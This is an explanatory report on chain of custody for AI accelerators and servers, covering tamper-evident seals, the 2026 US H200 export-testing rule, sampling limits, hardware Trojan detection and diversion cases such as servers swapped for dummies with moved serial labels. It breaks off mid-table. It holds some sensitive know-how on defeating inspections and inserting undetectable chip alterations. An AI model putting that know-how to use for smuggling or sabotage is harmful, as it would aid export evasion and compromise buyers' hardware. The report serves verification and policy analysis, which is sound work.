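# Chain of custody for AI hardware: when one inspection and a seal can support later trust

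## What an inspection, a seal and a custody record each prove

Chain of custody for AI hardware is the unbroken record of who held a piece of equipment, where, and in what condition, from the day somebody inspected it to the day somebody relies on it. The equipment is mostly accelerators and servers. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, that does the calculations AI needs. A server is the computer that houses accelerators in a data centre, often eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Both run firmware, the low-level software stored on the equipment's own chips that starts and controls them. Some shipments also contain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A shipment may cross several borders in a week and then stay for years in somebody else's building. Opening the equipment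 again is slow, expensive and often unwelcome, so governments and companies would like to inspect it once, apply a seal and rely on the result.

Suppose an inspector in Hungary opens a server. She compares the circuit boards with the manufacturer's drawings, reads the firmware versions, finds nothing wrong, closes the lid and fixes a numbered seal across it. A truck takes the server through Serbia and Bulgaria to a data centre in Türkiye, where it runs for three years. The inspecting party is the inspector's side, which relies on the seal after the inspection. The host is the company in Türkiye that physically holds the server.

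Her inspection report can prove what condition the server was in only on the afternoon she inspected it in Hungary. The custody record, with its waybills and signatures at each handover, proves that certain people said they had the server at certain times. It is only as reliable as those people, though it does narrow the search when something turns out to be wrong. If nobody has opened the server since that afternoon, what she found inside is probably still there. The seal is evidence of whether anyone has opened it, so it can carry her finding forward, which nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge. But the seal proves nothing until a person or an instrument reads it, because until then the inspecting party cannot tell whether the seal on a server in a Turkish rack is intact or torn.

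### Seals, locks and alarms

A seal only leaves evidence for somebody to find afterwards, though people often expect it to keep intruders out. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, contrasts it with a lock, which delays entry, and a burglar alarm, which alerts guards during a break-in. Johnston, who headed a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that looked for ways to defeat seals, objects to calling any seal "tamper-proof" because many break easily and are useful only in that an intruder has trouble repairing them. Engineers are wary of using the word for any device, and Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, reports that they treat it as merely an aspiration.

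Computer security makes the same division in its own terms. Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) describes tamper-resistant equipment as working like a bank vault, using steel and weight to slow an attacker. Its example is the cash machine, which thieves had begun to haul away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. Tamper-responding equipment detects interference as an alarm does, but an isolated machine has no guard to call, so it usually reacts by erasing secret keys. Tamper-evident equipment leaves a trace that an inspector can find, such as white paint that bleeds red when scratched.

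A barrier and a seal each have a weakness when used alone. A vault's owner may never learn of a neat break-in, and a seal doesn't prevent one. Weingart therefore favours layering them. If a barrier that takes days to get through has a tamper-evident outer layer, a regular audit may catch an attack before it succeeds.

Which kind matters most depends on what could be lost. If the server in Türkiye holds model weights, discovering next spring that somebody copied them last autumn is of little use, and only resistance or an immediate response protects them. If the concern is a hidden change to the hardware, late discovery may be good enough, because the inspecting party can still stop trusting the machine, provided it has not already relied on the machine for anything irreversible.

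### Checking the seal without opening the box

Seals appeal largely because they save labour. Cheap disposable seals for railway cars appeared in the 1880s and 1890s, and, as Johnston recounts, a railway that found the seal intact on arrival did not need to inventory the car. This was a seal check, which means examining the seal without opening what it closes. Re-inspection, which the railway skipped, means opening the equipment and examining its contents again. People discussing sealed hardware tend to confuse the two, but an arrangement without re-inspection can still include many seal checks.

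International road freight has worked this way for decades. Article 5 of the United Nations' *TIR Convention* (1975), a customs treaty for goods in transit, generally exempts goods in sealed vehicles from examination at customs offices along the way, but allows exceptions to prevent abuse (text as printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series*, 1978). The convention has 79 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union; Brazil joined in January 2026.

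The Hungarian server could travel under these rules, and the *TIR Handbook*, a United Nations guide to the system, describes the procedure. Customs officers at departure check the load against the carnet, the document that travels with the truck. They then seal the load compartment and write the seal's number in the carnet. Officers check the seals when the truck leaves Hungary, enters and leaves Serbia, enters and leaves Bulgaria, and enters Türkiye. At each border they detach a sheet from the carnet, so that every country can compare what came in with what went out. Officers therefore check the seals six times without re-inspecting the load, unless they suspect fraud, find a faulty seal or see some sign that the carnet has been altered.

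The truck is an easier case than the server, however. Its journey ends within days or weeks, when customs at the destination remove the seals, whereas the server's seal has to last through years of operation, heat and maintenance visits. Customs authorities also risk losing mainly duties and taxes, which the TIR system covers with a guarantee of up to 100,000 euros per carnet since 2016, but a guarantee can't reverse the copying of model weights. The dependence on the first inspection does carry over to AI hardware. The handbook calls stringent and complete controls at departure pivotal, because every later office relies on them.

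Nuclear safeguards use the same arrangement over much longer periods. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can seal a cask of nuclear material and return years later to check whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA uses seals and cameras partly to reduce how often it has to remeasure the material. But according to its safeguards glossary, an anomaly does not necessarily show that material is missing, and inspectors ultimately settle the question by verifying the material itself. People break seals by accident and in emergencies, and the same will happen in data centres. If an agreement on AI hardware ruled out re-inspection in every case, the inspecting party would have no way to find out whether a broken seal meant tampering.

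### Five conditions for later trust

For the inspector's afternoon in Hungary to support trust in Türkiye three years later, all of the following have to be true:

1. The item was sound when the inspector examined it.
2. The item present now is the same item.
3. The seal covers every way in.
4. Entry leaves a trace, and a competent person looks for it.
5. The property that people trust does not change by itself.

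The inspection provides the evidence that a device is sound, and a seal cannot add to that evidence. An implant is a hidden hardware or firmware change that lets somebody spy on, control or disable a device. If it was there before the device was sealed, it can remain there under an intact seal. The IAEA even seals unverified material to "freeze" it until inspectors can measure it, so a seal can work as intended while the contents are still unknown.

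The number on a seal identifies only the seal, so other evidence must tie the seal to the server and show that the server is the one in the inspection report. Seals should at least be numbered, because an intruder can replace an unnumbered seal with another from the same box. Railways treated a wrong serial number as tampering, just as they did a broken strap. AMD's *Physical Security* notes that FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, requires uniquely numbered or otherwise identifiable seals at the third of its four security levels. The equipment can also provide evidence of its identity. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a measurement of random manufacturing variation that serves as a fingerprint or key and is hard to copy. Attestation is a statement about a device's identity and the software it runs, which the device signs with a secret key stored inside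 it. Either can authenticate a chip, but the rest of the chassis may still have changed.

The IAEA treats the seal as one part of a sealing system that also includes the container and the means of attaching the seal, and it wants all three examined. Its inspectors may seal a spent-fuel container to an immovable object so that nobody has to lift it to check the bottom. The technical rules for TIR vehicles, in *Annex 1 Specimen TIR Carnet* (2020), forbid concealed spaces and any wall or floor parts that someone could remove and replace from outside without leaving obvious traces. A server is a poor container by these standards because it has removable panels, fan openings and power supplies that technicians swap while it runs. It also has network ports, and someone can change the firmware through one of them without touching the lid.

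A trace of tampering is useful only if an inspection finds it. Weingart says that tamper-evident equipment needs an audit policy that people follow, since otherwise nobody may learn whether or when a breach took place. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) defines defeating a seal as getting at the contents without leaving evidence that "the inspection protocol used for that seal" can detect. The same strip of tape may therefore be a decent seal in one programme and worthless in another, depending on who inspects it and how. Johnston found that most inspectors have no genuine sample to compare with the seal they are checking, and that some claim to have made checks they never made. His team defeated every design it studied, but he also thought many of the attacks had cheap remedies, most often changes to how people install and check the seal.

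AI hardware differs most from a boxcar of grain in how hard it is to keep the trusted property unchanged. After a firmware update, the server no longer runs what the inspector examined, but refusing the update leaves in place every flaw that researchers have found since. An untouched machine can therefore become unsafe because someone published a discovery about it. Physical protection also becomes outdated. Weingart warned that any judgement of a physical security system depends on its date and needs to be repeated periodically, and he pointed to the five-year review cycle of the FIPS 140 standard. Ownership can change too. If the Turkish company is sold to a buyer whom the exporter would have turned down, the approval behind the shipment rests on outdated facts, even though the seal is intact and the server is in its rack.

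Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. If each of the five conditions independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 77 per cent. Making the seal check perfect raises that only to about 81 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why buying a better seal often helps less than expected.

### Diversion, implants and secret use

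So far, this report has used "trust" to mean several things. People who rely on sealed AI hardware have different concerns, and evidence that settles one concern may be irrelevant to another.

An exporter mostly fears diversion, the movement of equipment to a user or country for which it was not approved. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that exporters and the US Commerce Department have no reliable way of knowing who holds AI chips after export. It describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. An inspector's count at the data centre would have been correct until the chips left, and seals on the server lids would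 have stayed unbroken during the move. To detect diversion, the exporter needs repeated evidence of where the chips are and who holds them. One of the paper's proposals is to time signals between a chip and servers at known locations, which puts an upper limit on how far the chip can be from them.

A buyer who has the server knows where it is, but may fear that someone put an implant in it before it was sealed, in a factory or warehouse the buyer never saw. A seller's seal shows at best that nobody has interfered since the seller closed the box, which doesn't help a buyer who suspects the seller or the seller's government. This suspicion has precedent. CNAS describes the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency presented as a security device and which contained a built-in back door for government officials. Checking a seal would not have revealed that back door. The buyer needs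 someone they trust to inspect the server thoroughly enough to find an implant or back door.

When states have agreed on limits to AI development, the state hosting the servers might secretly modify them or use them for forbidden work. That state has physical possession of them, years to work and perhaps a national laboratory. A good seal that is checked regularly gives meaningful evidence of whether a server has been modified, but almost none of how it has been used, because the host can run a forbidden training job without opening the server. To detect forbidden use, the other states need records of what the server has computed, from attestation or from tamper-resistant meters of the kind CNAS describes, which count operations or measure power drawn. They also need a way to choose which of many thousands of servers to inspect.

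When all of these worries apply to the same machine, addressing one can interfere with another. If the Turkish company opens the lid to look for implants, it destroys the evidence that the exporter or a treaty partner was relying on, but otherwise it has to take the seller's word. The obvious remedy is for the buyer's experts to examine the server in Hungary alongside the inspector before anyone seals it, and for both sides to accept the seal. There is a rough precedent in nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA has formal joint-use arrangements for sharing seals and other equipment with a state or a plant operator, with extra measures to keep its own conclusions independent.

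## What testing H200 chips before export to China can and cannot show

The H200 is an accelerator from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Since January 2026, the new licensing policy has required an independent American laboratory to test H200s before they are exported to China. The lab tests the chips in the United States, the chips then go to data centres run by Chinese companies, and American law requires no second test. How far the test can support later trust in the chips depends on what the lab was looking for.

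Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse to license H200 exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, its export-control office, changed that with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January. Officials now decide case by case when the buyer is in China or Macau and the chip is under two limits. Its "total processing performance" must be below 21,000, and it must exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 is well under both limits. Nvidia rates it at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800, and its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second.

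### Who tests, and what the lab measures

The exporter picks the lab, but the lab must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, may control it. The lab may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and it may gain nothing from the export except its fee. The Bureau can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and exporters who used that lab then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

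The rule names four quantities for the lab to confirm:

- processing performance, the score described above;
- memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory;
- interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model together;
- memory capacity, counting the memory built into the same package as the processor.

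The lab checks that each is at or below the figure in the licence application. It then certifies that the exporter described the chip's capabilities accurately, and the exporter files the certificate with the Bureau before the shipment leaves.

"At or below" makes sense for an export control, because Washington is worried about chips that are too powerful. But a chip can also pass if it performs worse than its description, so an alteration that slowed it slightly would make it more likely to pass.

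The regulation requires a review of every shipment, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule allows the lab to choose a representative sample from a batch instead of reviewing every chip. The Bureau sets no sample size and does not define a batch. Press coverage has made the test sound more thorough than it is. The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, a Reuters story, reported that a lab would review the chips before shipment, which readers could easily have taken to mean every chip.

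*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a press release the Bureau of Industry and Security issued two days before the rule appeared, added to the confusion by stating that the testing verifies a product's "performance and security". The four quantities in the rule all concern performance. The Bureau describes its list as "including but not limited to" those four, so a lab could check more, but nothing requires it to search for an implant, read the firmware or open the package.

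After the test, the rule relies on the exporter's certifications. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, list certain remote users, and confirm that the chips are not for military use. The Bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The rule does not require a seal on the tested chips, a list of their serial numbers or a custody record from the lab to the data centre.

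The missing seal matters little for the U.S. government's question about performance, because the H200's speed comes from its design and a Chinese buyer cannot turn one into a newer model. But a seal or custody record could show that the crate at the airport holds chips from the batch the lab sampled, and whether anyone had accessed the chips between the lab and the buyer.

### What became of the shipments in 2026

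The second of those matters stopped being theoretical during the year, because many of the chips got stuck on the way.

Deliveries started slowly. American officials had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s by May, but none had received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), another Reuters report. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that exports so far were "minimal". By then Beijing was restricting the trade more tightly than Washington. The technology journalist Luke James reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), that ByteDance and Tencent were getting their first deliveries under Chinese import licences. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000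 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

In November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending import approval from Beijing. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and that small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

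Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a figure that covers the whole Hopper family, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even if all those sales were H200s, they would amount to only about 90,000 chips at the price of roughly $27,000 each that Reuters reported in January. The stockpile in Hong Kong would be worth some $16 billion at the same price, which is hard to reconcile with the sales figure. Nvidia may not have booked most of those chips as sold, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Either way, the public record doesn't establish who owns several hundred thousand restricted accelerators.

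In early December 2026, licensed shipments have stopped and, according to the latest reporting, the stockpile is still waiting. Congress is moving to tighten the rules. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence act. One would require a mechanism for tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. This would address diversion, which the lab's tests do not measure. Another would block sales to China of chips one generation beyond the H200 for at least 18 months.

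TSMC, the contract manufacturer, makes the chips in Taiwan. They then enter the United States, where a 25 per cent tariff applies, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. The lab tests its sample there, and the batch leaves for China. If the chips in Hong Kong followed that route, the certificates describe samples tested before a long stay in storage, during which the rule required no seal.

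### Ten altered chips in a batch of ten thousand

Sampling is a sensible way to answer the Commerce Department's question. Suppose Nvidia had understated the H200's memory bandwidth in its application. Every chip built to that design would exceed the stated figure by the same amount, so testing one would reveal the error. Testing the other 9,999 would cost a lot and add almost nothing beyond a check for faulty instruments.

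An alteration to a few chips is much harder to catch. If someone has tampered with 10 chips in a batch of 10,000 and the lab draws 100 at random, each altered chip has a 99 per cent chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all ten stay out is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent, so the lab has roughly a 10 per cent chance of drawing at least one. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

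| Altered chips in a batch of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 64% | more than 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

The lab would have to take nearly 2,600 chips, about a quarter of the batch, to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the ten altered chips. These figures also assume a random draw. If an insider knows which crates the lab will open, the altered chips can go in the others, and the chance of drawing one falls towards zero.

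The chance of detecting an altered chip is the chance of drawing it for testing multiplied by the chance that the test reveals the alteration. The second probability is close to one for a chip with too much memory bandwidth. It is close to zero for a chip with an implant that lies dormant until it receives a particular signal, because until then the chip performs exactly as its specification describes. If the ten altered chips had such implants, a lab that ran the four measurements on all 10,000 chips would still pass all ten.

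A smuggler wouldn't bother to alter only ten chips, since the profit is in volume, but an intelligence service might if it knew which ten were going to a particular customer. A few altered machines in the right data centre could be more useful to it than thousands scattered across a country, and someone would be less likely to discover them in a teardown.

### Beijing's opposite worry

Washington's test is meant to show that the chips are no better than promised. Beijing has worried that American chips might contain something extra.

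The dispute broke out over the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed to fit under earlier American limits. In July 2025, about two weeks after the United States lifted a ban on selling the chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to discuss possible security vulnerabilities in it. The concern stemmed at least partly from American officials' talk of building trackers into exported hardware, according to Windows Central's *Some Suspect They Might Already Exist* (2025). That talk is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence about what is in an H20. No technical finding of a back door has become public.

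Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in a blog post that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued mainly from incentives, saying that a secret way in would be a weakness criminals could find too, and that its discovery would wreck trust in American technology. He also wrote that the Clipper chip's back door had made people distrust the systems that used it.

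Nvidia's incentives are some evidence against a back door, because the company would lose an enormous amount if anyone found one. But a company ordered to install a back door would publish the same denial. Nvidia also cannot vouch for changes that someone else made without its knowledge, for instance at the factory or in transit. The Clipper example shows that back doors are bad for business, but also that an American agency once built one into a chip.

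The lab test in the January rule does not help China. A Chinese regulator has little reason to accept a certificate from a lab that must be American and reports, through the exporter, to the US government. Even if both sides trusted the lab, the four measurements would not show whether a chip has a hidden function, so China would need a deeper inspection.

### Looking inside the silicon

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. To look for one, engineers can strip the chip down, photograph its layers with a scanning electron microscope and compare the images with the design file the factory used. They usually compare standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks that each perform one logical operation and that designers assemble into a digital chip.

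Some alterations leave the shape of the circuit unchanged. Becker and three colleagues (2013) described hardware Trojans made by changing the type of dopant in existing transistors, without adding circuitry. Dopants are traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The team tested the method on the designs of a random number generator used in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors and a cryptographic component meant to resist eavesdropping. According to a passage quoted in Threatpost's *researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans*, the altered circuit looked legitimate on every wiring layer, so it resisted close optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip", a reference sample known to be clean.

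"Undetectable" is too strong a word, because later work, including *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), treats dopant-level changes as visible in principle to advanced imaging. The difficulty is examining a whole modern chip this way. The 2015 paper calls detection extremely difficult in practice and cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. *T-TER* (2019), a paper on preventing Trojans, describes dopant-level changes as detectable and as giving an attacker only limited control. The longer 2014 version of *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, showed that an attack was possible but noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice.

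Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes an unusually good test of how well ordinary imaging detects changes that it can see. A team led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker had four real chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the design files for all of them. They couldn't tamper with finished chips, so a colleague altered the design files instead, creating 40 small differences between the files and the chips. The others then searched for these differences without knowing what or where they were. They took several thousand images and compared more than 1.5 million standard cells.

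They found 37 of the 40, including all of those on the three larger sizes. The three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 good cells.

Those false alarms come to one in 3,000 cells, which Puschner reasonably called a very good rate, but it would still be a burden for a large accelerator. Nvidia's Hopper processor has 80 billion transistors. If that meant a billion standard cells, the same rate would produce more than 300,000 false alarms on one clean chip, and a person or a tool would have to clear each one. The H200's features are also far smaller than 28 nanometres, and the method began to miss things as features got smaller.

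The Bochum team hoped that better microscopes, cleaner rooms and smarter algorithms would close the gap, and a follow-up using the same images suggests they were partly right. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) compared cells by the positions of their vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. On the original challenge, this method missed none of the changes, but it raised many more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

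But they also found that an attacker could choose changes more cleverly than the 2023 study had. In the 28-nanometre chip's cell library, five pairs of cells perform different functions but have identical patterns of vias. The 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had pairs with nearly identical patterns. In most of the look-alike pairs, one cell outputs a one where the other outputs a zero. Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish them. Imaging that picks up dopants might distinguish some, but the team expects it to be costly to do uniformly across a whole chip.

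Working only in design files and simulation, Dorschel and colleagues found that swapping two or three cells for their twins was enough to make a small open-source processor treat every program as fully privileged. This would expose encryption keys and disable the checks on firmware. The fault would become obvious as soon as ordinary software reached something it should not, and they expect that a stealthier version would need more changes. They never manufactured the chip.

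The remedy is to leave the look-alike cells out of the design. When the researchers told the design software to avoid all nine types in the 28-nanometre library, the chip grew by only 0.013 per cent and its power use rose by only 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert the banned cells, but the design would no longer contain legitimate cells that they could be mistaken for. Only the designer can take this precaution, and only before production, so it isn't available to a buyer of finished chips.

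### What imaging would cost, and whom it would convince

Preparing a chip for imaging destroys it, so the lab has to infer from the chips it images that the others are sound. The inspecting party faces the sampling problem again, at a much higher price. Suppose ten chips have been altered in a batch of 10,000 H200s, worth $270 million at $27,000 each. Destroying 100 of them would cost $2.7 million, before any imaging costs, for a 10 per cent chance of including an altered chip. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would mean destroying about $70 million worth.

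Tests that leave the chip intact reveal less. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray tomography sharp enough for the purpose has so far needed a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging lacks the resolution. Engineers can also measure a chip's power use or other electrical behaviour and compare it with a reference chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* reports that this typically works only if the Trojan is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the whole design. If that decade-old figure still holds, 8 million extra transistors might go unnoticed on an 80-billion-transistor processor. The comparison also needs a reference chip known to be clean, and Becker asks in conference slides how to get one.

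The imaging studies avoid that question by starting from a trusted design file. Puschner's team had the files because one of its members had designed the chips. Dorschel's team assumes that the design was trustworthy when it left the designer, and looks only for changes made afterwards. That assumption is right for Nvidia if it wants to know whether a factory built what it ordered. But Beijing can't make the same assumption if it fears that Nvidia put in a back door on American orders. The back door would be in the design file, so the chip would match the file and the comparison would find nothing wrong.

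Chinese analysts would instead have to work out from the pictures what the whole circuit does, or get Nvidia to hand over its most valuable designs and explain them. They would also have to examine the firmware, which can hold a back door that leaves no trace in the silicon and can change with the next update.

### Devices altered before the buyer ever saw them

The best-known recent case of equipment altered at manufacture is the pagers that Israel arranged to have built with explosive hidden in the battery. In September 2024, thousands of these pagers, belonging to members of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, exploded at almost the same time, and walkie-talkies exploded a day later. The explosions killed dozens of people and injured thousands. Reuters reported that October that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport security scanners when they arrived, and that they had not set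 off an alarm.

According to that account, the buyer suspected roughly the right thing and tested for it, but whoever built the pagers had prepared for the test. A seal would have been useless because the alteration came before the pagers were finished. An unbroken custody record would have led back to the people who altered them.

Every pager in the consignment had been altered, however, so someone who knew what a battery of that type should contain might have exposed the alteration by taking a single pager apart. By contrast, if only ten accelerators in 10,000 are altered, a small sample will probably miss them. An inspecting party that worries about both cases has to pay for a very deep examination of a few items, to catch alterations shared by the whole batch, and a cheaper check on every item, to catch isolated ones. The January rule requires only a shallow examination of a few items.

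*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, surveys possible attacks from a chip's design through its manufacture, along with the defences against them. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and proposes combining several, with the most demanding checks reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. It also calls for neutral bodies to do the verifying, and for ways of sharing data that protect manufacturers' secrets.

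Checking during manufacture might produce evidence about chips that people go on to use, which destructive imaging cannot. But rival governments would have to agree on who may watch a production line in Taiwan, and Nvidia and TSMC would have to let them in. The proposal for neutral verifiers also conflicts with the current American rule, which requires a lab headquartered in the United States. A certificate from that lab may satisfy the Commerce Department about bandwidth, but it was not designed to reassure the Chinese government.

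As a modest first step, both sides could draw chips at random from the same batch before it leaves the United States. Each would send its share to a lab of its choice, to test or destroy as it saw fit. Each could then rule out some, though not all, alterations common to the whole batch without relying on the other's word. The findings would apply to the remaining chips only if nobody could swap or open them on the way. To guard against this, the two sides would need a list of serial numbers and a seal that both accept, and somebody in Hong Kong to check them.

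## The Supermicro case and the problem of identifying a server

A list of serial numbers helps an inspector only if the number on a machine belongs to that machine. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They alleged that a warehouse in Southeast Asia, where the buyer claimed to be storing the servers, instead held replicas with serial-number stickers.

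### The route through Taiwan and Southeast Asia

The main public account of the case is the Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the indictment. The three men are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a senior executive and board member of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors do not name the manufacturer, but Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators.

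By the prosecutors' account, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China without the required US export licence. The orders passed the manufacturer's internal approvals because false records named Company-1 as the end user.

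Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants hid the missing servers' absence by setting out thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of the manufacturer's servers, where Company-1 claimed to keep the real ones. The dummies were allegedly there when the manufacturer's auditors came in August 2025, and some were used again for a later Commerce Department inspection. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, dates the staging for that inspection to December. Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers, and put the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance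 cameras recorded them doing this.

The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the government's inspection. Its summary does not state how closely either set of inspectors looked or whether the dummies convinced them.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. An October article in Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, gave Liaw's trial date as 2 November. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt but does not settle what Liaw or Chang did, and the dollar figures and the number of dummies are still prosecutors' claims. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that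 its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### An order that avoided inspection

A second case, in Taiwan, concerns an inspection that apparently never took place. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people for allegedly smuggling Nvidia's B300 accelerators to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, relying on the trade newspaper Digitimes, describes the controls they allegedly evaded. Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 servers only to approved buyers, who had to promise not to resell them to customers in places such as China. Orders for eight or more servers triggered an on-site inspection.

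A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech reportedly got onto the list, declared itself the end user and ordered 130 servers, 16 times the number that should have triggered a visit. Supermicro reportedly didn't make the visit because the order went through a distributor, Albatron Technology. A label that was harder to move would not have helped, because nobody from Supermicro went to read it.

False labels can also hide a real accelerator. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports on Fanyue Gong, whom American prosecutors charged with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". An undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Prosecutors charged another man, Benlin Yuan, with helping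 to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were bound for China. If that allegation is true, better labels would not have solved the problem, because the inspectors were part of it.

### Telling a server from its replica

Manufacturers put serial numbers on boxes and lids so that warehouse staff can count stock quickly. A serial number can identify a server as long as nobody gains by moving the number to another machine. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, somebody stood to gain a great deal by doing so, and the sticker came off with heat. The servers in China did not need their stickers because their new owners did not have to show them to an inspector.

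One remedy is a mark that nobody can separate from the object, such as a physically unclonable function (PUF) or another fingerprint that the manufacturer records before shipment and an inspector measures again later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is interested in such methods, and *Measurement Research Could Help Devices Tell You If They’ve Been Tampered With* (Horansky, 2026) presents radio-frequency fingerprinting as a way to protect buyers from substandard devices. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel built a proof of concept that re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.

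A small test can miss an error rate that would matter at the scale of an export programme. If 100 comparisons produce no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which would mean about 300 wrong answers in an audit of 10,000 chips. The mark also has to be in the accelerators, because an authentic chassis would pass a check of the chassis even if its accelerators had been removed.

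The inspector could instead use a form of attestation, in which she sends the chip a new random number and the chip signs and returns it. A non-working dummy cannot reply, and a recorded reply fails because the number is new. This check is fast and needs no sticker, but on its own it shows only that the real chip is switched on somewhere and that messages can reach it. Tee and Happel add that an adversary who holds the chip may be able to extract its signing key, so they prefer to recognise the hardware itself.

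The third remedy is to arrive without warning, pick some boxes and switch the servers on. Preparing the dummies took time, and announcing an inspection date in advance gives the host that time. For this reason, Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, and points out that nuclear inspectors make such visits alongside scheduled ones.

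| Check | Result with a non-working dummy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the accelerator | No match with the manufacturer's record | Errors at scale; no record of chips already sold |
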